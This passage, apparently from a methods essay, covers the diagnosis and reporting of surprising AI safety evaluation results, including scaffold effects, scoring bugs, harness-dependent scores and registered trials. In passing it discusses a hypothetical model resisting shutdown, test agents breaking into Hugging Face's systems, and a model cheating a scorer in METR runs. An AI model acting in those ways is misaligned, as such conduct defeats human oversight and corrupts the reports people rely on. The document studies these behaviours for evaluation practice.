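This is sensible advice, but it leaves most decisions until after the results arrive. It gives no figure for "substantial", no limit on the search, and no rule for what to conclude if the search fails. Reading mainly failed runs is also selective sampling. The comparison with published scores uses an exploratory set, for which the guidance suggests two to five questions. With five questions answered once each, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a badly broken server. The guidance also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave and only partly covers tests of agents, so many safety experiments fall outside it.

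A plan can fill the gaps with three entries. One is a budget, such as ten working days and 8,000 runs. Another is a list of admissible explanations, which would normally be the factors that make up the environment, faults in execution or scoring, and the model itself. If the team thinks of a new explanation during the search, it adds it to the list with a date before testing it. The last entry is a rule for each finding:

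| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| A named factor accounts for part of the gap | Restoring that factor alone moves the rate, in fresh runs, by an amount whose 95% interval lies entirely beyond the equivalence margin |
| The model accounts for part of the gap | The anchor passes, and the 95% interval for the difference between the models in one environment lies entirely beyond the margin |
| Unexplained | Whatever remains when the budget runs out |

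Under these rules, a team can conclude that the model has changed only if it has evidence of the change itself. Looking for a fault and finding none is not enough, because there may be a fault the team did not check for.

Suppose the team in the example had agreed to ignore differences of up to 3 points. The 14-point effect of the environment clearly exceeds this margin. The 4-point effect of the model has an interval of 1.0 to 7.0, so the new model probably does resist less, but the team has not shown that the difference exceeds 3 points. Showing that would take more than 9,000 runs in each of the two cells. If the budget does not allow this, the team should report the estimate with its interval and leave the question open.

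Researchers can be certain of an effect without knowing its cause. In another experiment, *Where Reliability Lives* compared two groups of agents. When the settlement refused an action, agents in the first group received a specific reason, while those in the second received only a general failure signal. The settlement accepted 16 actions in every run of the first group and 24 in every run of the second. The researchers had expected no such difference, because no part of the agents' program used the reasons to make decisions. They report the effect as real and its mechanism as "unattributed".

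### Checking the results that nobody doubts

The procedure so far starts only when the trigger fires, so it misses any fault that produces the expected number. In the shutdown example, the new model might resist in 12% of runs while a faulty scorer wrongly counts another 18% as resistance. The team would then find the 30% it expected and publish it.

Even careful searches for faulty tasks tend to look for errors that make agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which agents act as customer-service staff for an airline, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those on which stronger agents did worse. Excluding the faulty tasks raised the average score, which counts a task as passed only if the agent succeeds in all five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the agents scored only about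 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the average. The researchers checked each task by hand, and the errors appear to be real. But a search that begins with failures will rarely find a task that lets agents pass when they should not.

Recomputing the number, checking the scorer and reading 30 random transcripts takes perhaps a day, so a team can do this for every headline result. The anchor and the crossed design take too much work to run every time. A team with many results can run the full procedure on, say, one in ten of the unsurprising ones. It should draw them with a random number it fixed before the results came in, and give them the same budget as the surprises.

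## How much the environment has mattered in published tests

Several studies published in 2026 show how much a score can change while the model stays the same. In the most detailed, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras of Harvard University put the same questions to six models with and without scaffolds and analysed 60,112 answers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The paper has changed since it first appeared, so the figures below come from the version of 1 October 2026.

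### Six models with and without scaffolds

Gringras asked each question in four ways:

- **Direct access:** one call that contains the question.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and may use a calculator, a notepad and a text search of its own prompt.
- **Critic:** a second copy of the model reviews the first answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** one call splits the task into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a last call, the reducer, combines the answers.

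Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and the sycophancy set tests whether a model gives in to an opinion the user has stated. The fourth, XSTest/OR-Bench, tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

With direct access, 75.9% of all answers were safe. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, and both passed the equivalence test at the registered margin of 2 points. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 8.1. The changes on individual benchmarks, in percentage points, were much less uniform:

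| Benchmark | Questions | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 800 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | 500 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | 500 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All | 2,617 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The critic looks harmless overall because its losses on BBQ nearly cancel its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy. The pooled figure for map-reduce also depends on how many questions each benchmark contains. If all four benchmarks counted equally, the score would fall by about 5 points.

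The ReAct result is weaker evidence about real agents than it seems, because the scaffold called the model a second time only if the model had used a tool. This happened in about 24% of the runs with usable logs. In the other runs, ReAct amounted to a single call with longer instructions.

### Opposite movements on the same questions

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce left the average almost unchanged. But Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion on 49.0% of the questions with direct access and only 32.2% under map-reduce, a fall of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. With about 500 questions per model, sampling error would rarely produce a change of more than 6 points. The other three models changed by −4.2 to +3.3 points. Gringras excluded Gemini's 2,000 sycophancy calls because the provider had answered them with an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

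Each of these questions describes a user with certain views. The sub-questions that map-reduce generated repeated those views in 50% of cases for Opus and 26% for Llama. Opus resisted the user's opinion 19% of the time when its sub-questions repeated the views and 46% of the time when they did not, which may explain part of the contrast between the two models. However, Gringras chose this analysis after seeing the data, and he sorted the questions by what the models wrote in the same runs he was trying to explain. The models may have repeated the user's views on the questions where they would have agreed anyway.

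Llama's higher score does not show that the scaffold made it more independent either, because a model that almost always sides with the user will score higher even if the scaffold only makes its answers more random.

Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explains 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Much of the 15.1% probably comes from some benchmarks being harder than others. The 0.5% understates how much scaffolds can matter, because it is an average in which opposite effects cancel. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA, the best and worst of the four set-ups were 47.5 points apart.

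### Tracing the loss to missing answer options

A BBQ question might offer the options "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". Gringras recorded 723 calls inside the map-reduce scaffold to find out what happened to such options. Lettered options appeared in 75 of the 150 tasks that entered the scaffold. They reached the first worker in none of 150 calls, the second in 3 of 148 and the third in 5 of 125. The reducer received the original question again, including the options. So the workers usually answered an open-ended question, and the reducer then had to turn their answers into a letter.

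Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause. When Gringras asked five of the models to reason at length with the options in view, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points. He also tried a map-reduce program from the widely used toolkit LangChain, which does give the workers the original question. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with that program and 28 with Gringras's own, although 4 points here is only two questions.

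The most direct check was to put the options back. Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and ran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA on five models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
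| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The five models together lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce and recovered 103 of them, about 60%, when the workers could see the options. This is good evidence that the missing options caused part of the fall, but the new runs also added a note to consider the options, and the options themselves restored some of the question's content. Gringras compared the new runs with stored answers from the main study, and rerunning the ordinary map-reduce scaffold alongside them would have made the comparison stronger. The estimates of the share each model recovered are also imprecise. For GPT-5.2, the 95% interval runs from 4% to 67%.

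### Why the format experiment cannot settle the cause

In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 questions in two forms, with lettered options and as open questions:

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
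| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Scores on the multiple-choice and open-ended forms differ by about 5 to 20 points, except on the small set of facts about AI. But a program graded the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. A lenient judge would raise the open-ended scores even if the models had given equivalent answers in both forms.

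Gringras had a model re-check 30 of the open BBQ answers, and it found no lenient verdicts. But by the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 checks is compatible with an error rate of almost 10%, about twice the BBQ difference. A better test would be to write out each chosen option as a sentence and have the same judge score it. If the difference remained, the scorer could not fully explain it.

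The experiment also does not reproduce map-reduce. Half of its runs used a scaffold with several workers, but every worker received the whole question. Open questions scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA, the two benchmarks on which map-reduce scored lower. If map-reduce had only turned multiple-choice questions into open ones, its scores on those benchmarks should have risen. This mismatch may have arisen because the workers lost other parts of the question, the reducer matched their answers to the wrong letters, or the judge in the format experiment graded too leniently.

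Scoring errors can look like real results, as two faults in a side project show. Gringras compared commercial agent frameworks and found a 48-point gap between two of them on factual questions. The scoring program searched for a single capital letter, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as an answer. After he corrected this, the gap shrank to 15 points. In the same project, the program left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. As a result, no model in any framework chose the "unknown" option, which looked like a dramatic increase in bias. He found both faults by reading the prompts and answers.

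### A quick recovery that depended on answer length

Training data can hide a similar difference. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model can recover from emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that may follow training on bad examples from a narrow domain. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-14B, on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. During training, they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers.

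Misbehaviour rose sharply in the first phase. About 40 safe examples then removed most of it, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. It looked as if a little safe training had both corrected the model and protected it against further risky advice.

Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so the training phases differed in answer length as well as safety. They repeated the training with new safe answers about as long as the risky ones. This time the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice.

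The control most clearly undermines the apparent immunity. According to the abstract, the rapid recovery itself also largely disappeared, but this is harder to confirm because the results after the control appear only in a graph, without a table of rates, and the graph's caption still describes a trend of realignment. The evidence also comes from one model, mostly one dataset, and only eight questions.

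The experiment also did not isolate length. Shortening an answer can change its content, and 40 long examples give the model more text to learn from than 40 short ones. A crossed design would train on long and short versions of both the safe and the risky answers. Because Rao and colleagues found the problem after seeing their results, their explanation is exploratory. A team can often catch this kind of difference before training by comparing the average example length in each dataset, which takes about a minute.

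### Two scores for one model on one day

ARC-AGI-3 tests models' capability on puzzle games they have not seen before. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter. A harness is the program that runs a test and passes information to and from the model. In the Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The adapter preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. Testing with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

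The two runs also used different levels of reasoning effort, but this does not explain the gap, because the 62.7% came from the maximum setting and the 99.9% from a lower one. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

News reports widely compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW acknowledges that its own launch coverage did too. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which the newer model scored 62.7%. The improvement on the same harness was therefore 55 points, rather than the 92 in the published comparison.

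OpenAI had already looked into Sol's score in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was "puzzled" by the low result because Sol had solved open problems in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, and Sol reached 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed older context. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's title claims a tripling, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

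This is one-sided debugging, because a developer searched for a fault after its own model did badly. The explanation still appears right, and ARC Prize's two scores for Astra support it.

### Listing where a replica may be unfaithful

Sometimes a team cannot copy the original environment and has to build an approximation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, built a small replica of the conditions and listed three important differences from the original:

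- The replica was simpler. Agents might concentrate on the few openings it offered, which could raise the rate of misbehaviour.
- Only one agent was real. A program simulated the others by leaving notes in a shared folder.
- In one scenario, planted notes suggested that other agents had obtained files like the one the agent needed. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what notes the real agents saw, and Slocum and colleagues call this "the most likely place our replication is unfaithful".

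The list comes before the results in the paper, but nothing shows that it predates the runs. The third item seems to draw on the results, since it includes the notes' strong effect on how often agents asked for help.

Such a list protects a team better if the team writes and dates it beforehand and includes the expected direction of each effect. If the team has written that a simpler replica should raise the rate, it cannot later use the simplicity to explain away a low rate. It can also plan a test of the most doubtful item, which here would mean running the scenario with encouraging notes, with neutral notes and with no notes.

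### Is a dependence on the environment an artefact or a finding?

A serious objection to treating environment effects as errors to remove is that direct access is an environment too, so nobody ever observes a model on its own. If a model behaves differently inside a scaffold, that is a fact about the model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3, saying that benchmarks always measure the technical set-up together with the model.

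The objection holds only if the model's behaviour changed, not just its score. It does not apply to a gap that appears because a scoring program mistakes the word "I" for an answer. Nobody knows yet how much of the score difference between open and multiple-choice questions comes from a change in behaviour.

The model must also have received what it needed for the task. If a worker never saw the option "Not answerable", the result doesn't show that it tends to avoid that option. The resulting loss comes from the whole system, and it matters to anyone who runs such a system on multiple-choice questions. It may matter much less to people who type ordinary requests, which contain no lettered options to lose. A scaffold could still drop other important details from those requests, but these benchmarks don't measure how often.

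Another of Gringras's experiments meets both conditions. He gave six models 300 BBQ questions and had each model review its own answers in a chain of four calls. With minimal review instructions, accuracy changed by less than 4 points. With instructions that strongly emphasised looking for bias, accuracy fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and up to 22.0 for Mistral. On questions whose passage contained the answer, the models said "unknown" 31.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% without the review chain. The models had all the information and both versions used the same number of calls, so the wording of the instructions must have mattered. Gringras did not run the statistical tests he had registered for this experiment, so the figures are only a description of the models' behaviour.

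Comparing several models helps to show whether a finding is specific to one of them. An effect of the same size in every model may reflect the test more than any one model, but if the models shift by very different amounts, as Opus and Mistral did, the size of the shift depends on the model.

The kind of claim the team is making also matters. If a developer claims that a model never sabotages its own shutdown, one sound run in which it does so refutes the claim, however unusual the prompt. A claim about how often the model does it makes sense only for a stated environment. A claim that one model does it more than another requires testing both in the same environment, or at least in equally fair ones.

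François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed a rule for that last case. According to The Decoder, he rejects harnesses that were built for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the developer reports them along with the cost. This seems reasonable for a contest between models. A safety team also needs to know whether the environment resembles the one in which people will use the model.

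The wording of the claim should therefore name the environment and go no further than the comparison supports:

| Result | Too broad | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions score higher on sycophancy | Models are less sycophantic in open conversation | Two test procedures, with different scorers, gave scores 19.6 points apart |
| Map-reduce lowers scores | Scaffolds make models less safe | This scaffold lowered scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, partly because it dropped the answer options |
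| Opus falls on sycophancy under map-reduce | Opus is sycophantic | Opus resisted the user's opinion on 49% of these questions when asked directly and on 32% in this scaffold |
| Astra's two scores | Astra solves 99.9% of ARC-AGI-3 | Astra scored 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning and 62.7% when it kept only its notes |

The objection can also be used as an excuse. A team whose replication fails can claim that the behaviour "depends on the environment" and present the failure as a discovery, while a developer can dismiss an embarrassing result as an artefact of the test. To prevent both, the plan should state which environments the claim covers and what result in each would count against it. If the team first finds a dependence on the environment while diagnosing an unexpected result, that finding is still exploratory.

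## Reporting the outcome and changing the paper

After its diagnosis, the team returns to the draft it put on hold and decides which numbers and claims to change. Bias can come back at this point. The team might rewrite its hypothesis to fit a result it likes, or mention an unwelcome result only among the limitations. To prevent this, the plan can state in advance what the team may change after each diagnosis.

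### What each diagnosis permits

The examples below continue the invented shutdown test, in which the team expected resistance in 30% of runs and found 12%.

| Diagnosis | Permitted change | What must stay in the paper | Example wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring bug | Correct the number | The first number, the bug and the date of the fix | "17% of the runs that reached the warning; 12% as first scored" |
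| Environment difference | Narrow the claim to the environment | The results from both environments | "The old model resists in 30% of runs in the old environment and 16% in the new one" |
| Genuine effect | Revise the claim | The original prediction | "We expected no change, but the new model resists less in the same environment" |
| Unexplained | Report both results and withhold any explanation | The explanations the team tested | "30% last year and 12% this year; restoring the prompt and time limit did not close the gap" |
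| Invalid instrument | Give no verdict on the hypothesis | The check that failed, and the data | "The scorer misread one transcript in five, so we cannot say how often the model resists" |

The team may not delete the first result, move a threshold or reword the hypothesis in any of these cases. Reporting both the original and corrected results after a scoring bug also lets readers see which way each correction moved the result, and so whether the debugging was one-sided.

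An unexpected result with several causes needs several rows in the decision table. After running the crossed design described earlier, the team could narrow its claim to the environment, but it could not yet report that the new model resists less, because the part of the fall due to the model might be within the margin.

A team can use the verdict "invalid instrument", like "cannot answer", to avoid accepting an unwelcome result. The team should give this verdict only when the test fails a check already in the plan, and a colleague with no stake in the result should confirm the failure. If the effect is genuine and the team revises its claim, the new claim remains exploratory until the team tests it on fresh runs.

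Published guidance covers parts of this table. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for experiments that give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people who lack it. It advises researchers to record and justify deviations as they happen and to avoid changing a metric during a study. If they must change one, they should report both the original and the revised analysis. It also warns against searching for new metrics when the first ones show no effect. This advice applies equally well to tests of models alone, although nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow all 33 guidelines turn out better.

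### A deviation report that includes the effects

The October 2026 study *When the harness decides success* contains an unusually useful list of deviations. It examined what happens when a harness drops old parts of a conversation to save space. In the first experiment, a model saw a fact early in an episode and needed it later. After the harness dropped the fact, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna succeeded in 200 of 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, and in 15 of 200 when it could not.

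For each change to the plan, the list gives the dated record and the effect on the results. These are four of the entries, in condensed form:

| Change | Dated record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the study to a minimal version, with two sets of results already known | Amendment, 9 October | One counted run per game and set-up, and less statistical power than planned |
| Raised an output limit and replaced one run | Amendment, 10 October | A registered prediction holds, but it fails under the original rules |
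| Fixed the analysis code after reading the results | Decisions log, 10 October | Two verdicts change from "inconclusive" to "supported" |
| Forgot one run when listing the runs to do | Decisions log, 12 October | The run took place after the others |

Without the last column, readers would have to work out which changes mattered. The forgotten run probably did not matter, but listing it makes it easier to believe that the researcher left out nothing worse.

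The replaced run mattered a great deal. In the second experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash played four ARC-AGI-3 games and averaged 9.2 with the Standard harness and 71.8 with the Provider Adapter, a gap of 62.6 points. One registered prediction was that at least half of this gap comes from sending the model its own earlier reasoning. To measure that share, the study compared the Adapter with a similar set-up that did not send the reasoning back. That set-up averaged 36.3, so the share was:

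(71.8 − 36.3) / 62.6 = 57%

The 36.3 includes the replacement run, which scored 18.1. The run it replaced had scored 71.4, but it ended early because the model used up its output limit on reasoning and returned empty summaries. If the original run counts, the set-up averages 49.7 and the share becomes:

(71.8 − 49.7) / 62.6 = 35%

The prediction then fails. Raising the limit had a sound technical reason, and the maintainers of the harness later removed the limit because of the same failure. But the researcher made the change after seeing how the run had ended and how many levels it had cleared. The abstract reports the 57% with a warning that it depends on a single run. Putting the 35% first would have been better, because the registered rules produce that figure. Neither figure is reliable, because two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58.2 and 18.1.

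The fixes to the analysis code are easier to accept. One statistical fit had stopped three steps too early, and another check did not run because only one group of episodes contained any failures. The study reports both the original and corrected verdicts. The success rates were 100% and 7.5%, so few readers will suspect that the new code created the main effect.

The study also dropped a hypothesis about whether models can carry forward facts they have worked out from clues. The test was valid only if the model reasoned when it saw the clues, and the plan required this in at least 10 of 20 trial calls. The model reasoned in none of the first 20 calls and in 6 of 20 on a harder version. The study therefore reports the hypothesis as "not testable", the verdict for an invalid instrument.

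### A gate that nothing passed

A null result is easier to trust when the team decided beforehand to publish it. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) studied a way to reduce the compute used by reasoning models, which may write thousands of words before they answer. A popular method is to interrupt the model repeatedly, ask for its current answer, and stop once several answers in a row agree.

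Mo and colleagues defined 3,520 versions of this rule and three gates for judging them. The most cautious gate allowed a loss of at most 1 point of accuracy and required a saving of at least 10% of the text, with some saving in at least 80% of the test settings. The other two gates accepted larger losses in return for larger savings. They had also committed to not relaxing a gate that no version passed, and to reporting that result as the finding.

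No version passed any of the gates. Only 40 versions lost 1 point of accuracy or less, and the most any of them saved was 0.2%. The most accurate version that saved at least 10% lost 2.7 points.

They had at least two easy ways to reach a happier conclusion:

- On the problems set aside for training, 478 versions passed a gate. None of them passed on the separate problems that the plan used for the decision. A paper that reported only the training problems could have announced hundreds of successes.
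- The plan gave each of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed equal weight. With equal weight for each problem instead, the best version within the 1-point limit saves 9.1%. Anyone willing to change the weighting and round the 10% requirement down to 9% would have come very close to a pass, if not achieved one.

They report both facts and leave the gates alone.

A gate that nothing passes may also have been impossible to pass, like the ranking gate that Zhu and Zhang set too high. Mo and colleagues tested for this with a control, a different method called DEER that stops when the model is confident enough in a trial answer. DEER passed all three gates, and at the most cautious one it lost 0.33 points and saved 28%. The gates were therefore attainable, and the problem was using agreement as the signal to stop.

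An appendix states that the most cautious gate was empty for DEER as well, but the main text and the tables show DEER passing it. The appendix sentence may be left over from an earlier draft. An error here matters because the control makes the null result informative. Someone should check every stated verdict against the final table before publishing.

The null result also covers only one wording of the question that interrupts the model, and only competition mathematics problems. The researchers fixed the plan in their own repository rather than a public registry, so outsiders have less proof of its date.

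### Stopping under a rule and then testing again

A team that fails its own gate can still learn why and test a new idea. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, did this with Ouro, a small language model that passes its input through the same layers up to four times. Stopping after fewer of these passes, called loops, would save computing. Pagadala trained a probe to signal when to stop and compared it with Ouro's built-in signal.

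The first registered study required the probe to save at least 2 percentage points more of the loops than the built-in signal. It saved 2.4 points less, and the study stopped as planned.

Pagadala then explored the same data to find out why. The result depended on the rule for selecting each signal's settings. The first study had accepted any setting whose estimated loss of accuracy was at most 1 point. A stricter rule also required the upper end of the uncertainty around that loss to be at most 1 point. Under that rule, the probe saved 5.3 points more than the built-in signal.

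Publishing this as the result would have replaced a failed test with a successful one chosen afterwards. Pagadala instead registered a new study with a single confirmatory test and ran it once, on 8,517 questions that had been sealed until then. The probe again saved 5.3 points more, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 5.7, and passed the test. The estimate did not shrink on new data, probably because the exploratory estimate was based on about 20,000 questions and so was little affected by chance. The software was set to block a second run on the sealed questions, and it did so when Pagadala started one by mistake.

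The paper labels its evidence as confirmatory, secondary but specified in advance, exploratory, or emphasised after the fact. The labels matter because the secondary results make the pass look much less impressive:

- Under the original selection rule, the probe still saved 2.2 points less than the built-in signal on the sealed questions.
- A simple measure that needs no training saved almost as much as the probe. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.7.
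- Most of the probe's advantage came from one of the three benchmarks.

The new test therefore did not overturn the first study. A summary that mentioned only the successful registered test would be accurate but misleading, because the probe loses under one selection rule and wins under another.

### Two estimates from one biology trial

Which result a summary reports matters more when policymakers will read it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a registered trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together imitate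 the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The registered outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. Because so few people succeeded, Hong and colleagues afterwards also built a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. Using this model, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4.

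| | Registered outcome | Analysis chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do more people complete all three core tasks? | How much does AI help on a typical single task? |
| Ratio of success rates, AI to internet only | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Misleading summary | "AI made novices slightly worse" | "AI made novices 40% more successful" |

The two intervals have the same upper end by coincidence, since they come from different methods and answer different questions.

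The registered result is too imprecise to show that AI is useless. A single extra success in the AI group would have made the two rates practically equal, and the interval includes both a large fall and a more than twofold rise. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but at the rates they found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

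The pooled estimate does not show that AI helps either, because its interval includes a fall of about a quarter. The model's estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. However, researchers chose this analysis after the registered one turned out uninformative, and it concerns single tasks, so it does not contradict the finding on the whole sequence.

The trial is more informative if we look at differences instead of ratios. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 percentage points. A rough 95% interval for the actual difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 7. The trial therefore rules out the predicted gain but not the predicted ratio of 2.25, so whether the forecast failed depends on which measure is used.

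In a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a member of the trial's team reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. The interval for the difference supports this change. The team member describes the outcome as no significant effect on the whole sequence, with signs that AI helped at individual steps, and warns that such trials may underestimate what people can do with AI outside the laboratory. This summary is fair, but a policymaker who reads "no significant effect" without the interval may take it to mean "no effect".

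The paper's abstract gives the registered result first and labels the pooled estimate as post hoc. The discussion slightly overstates the evidence when it says that AI access improved performance in growing cells, one of the five tasks. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, which narrowly missed the threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059). The difference was significant only among people who had attended nearly every session. In a separate planned but exploratory analysis, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The evidence suggests a benefit, but the main analysis of success on that task did not establish one.

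Hong and colleagues also made two changes that could have looked suspicious, but they made both before they knew who had been in which group. They replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts and lowered the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original level.

A summary can give both estimates in two sentences: "Among 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without completed the core tasks (ratio 0.79, interval 0.24 to 2.62). A pooled analysis chosen afterwards suggests that AI may help with a typical task (ratio 1.42, interval 0.74 to 2.62)." Anyone who cites the trial today should add that it tested models from mid-2025.

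### Three time horizons for one model

A paper may also contain several results because one scoring decision has no obvious answer. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Its June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated.

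The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so the scoring rule matters more here than most differences between models. Each way of scoring a cheated run answers a different question:

- Counting it as a failure measures how long a task the model can complete within the rules.
- Counting it as a success measures how long a task it can get past the scorer by any means.
- Leaving it out measures performance on the remaining runs. This flatters the model if it cheats mainly on tasks that it could not have solved honestly.

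Publishing all three figures prevents METR from choosing a convenient one and lets readers pick the one that fits their question. But which figure is the main result depends on what METR decided before the test. If it already had a rule for handling cheating, the figure under that rule is the main result, and the other two show how much the result depends on the rule. If it had no rule, the result is the whole range, and quoting 11.3 or 270 hours alone would be misleading.

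Comparisons over time also need one scoring rule for every model, because a switch from counting cheating runs as failures to counting them as successes would look like a large gain in ability. A plan should therefore define cheating, name the person who decides doubtful cases, and choose a primary scoring rule. It should also state that the paper will report the results under the alternative rules and the rate of cheating, which may be the most important number in a safety test.

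### How one paper changed between versions

Papers also change after they first appear. A project summary of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, saved in February 2026, differs in several respects from the version of 1 October:

| | Summary saved in February | Version of 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Answers analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Loss under map-reduce | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Share of that loss attributed to the test format | 40 to 89% | 0 to 91% across five models, about 60% overall |
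| Reliability of the model rankings | 0.00 | 0.251, with a wide interval |

The main result did not change. The number of answers fell largely because Gringras excluded the 2,000 that came from the wrong Gemini model. The original count of 62,808 equals 2,617 questions times six models times four set-ups, so the summary had counted every planned answer. The exclusion does not explain the other 696 missing answers.

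The reliability figure changed the most. It measures how far the benchmarks agree about which models are safer. In its usual form, it is:

*G* = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(disagreement)/*k*]

*V*(model) is the variance between the models' overall levels of safety, *V*(disagreement) is the variance caused by models doing better on some benchmarks than on others, and *k* is the number of benchmarks. A value of 1 means the benchmarks rank the models consistently, and 0 means they have no detectable ranking in common. Analysts usually set a negative estimate of *V*(model) to zero, so a printed 0.00 can look more exact than it is. With only six models and four benchmarks, the estimate was bound to be imprecise, but the summary gave no interval.

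The summary also claimed that the models' safety rankings "reverse completely across benchmarks". Even a true value of 0.00 would not support that, because it would mean the rankings are unrelated, not opposite. Four benchmarks also cannot all reverse one another's rankings, because if the second reverses the first and the third reverses the second, the first and third agree.

The October figure supports a weaker claim, that these benchmarks do not establish a common ranking. This is still enough to support the summary's practical advice not to rely on a single combined safety score, but not the stronger idea that a model's place on one benchmark gives no information about its place on another.

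The October version also acknowledges that items in the sycophancy set did not measure sycophancy. The table of permitted changes classes this as an invalid instrument, so no answers to those items can support a verdict about sycophancy. Faulty items and answers from the wrong model could both distort the rankings, but the two reliability figures alone cannot show how much each contributed to the change.

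Gringras disclosed the exclusion of the Gemini answers and the reason for it. The February summary was harder to check because it had no date or version number, so readers could not tell that a later version had replaced its figures. A team that corrects a paper should also correct the project page, the policy brief and any other summary, and put the old figure, the new figure and the date side by side. Many people will read only the summary, and some will already have quoted the old number.

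## Thresholds that bind a release decision

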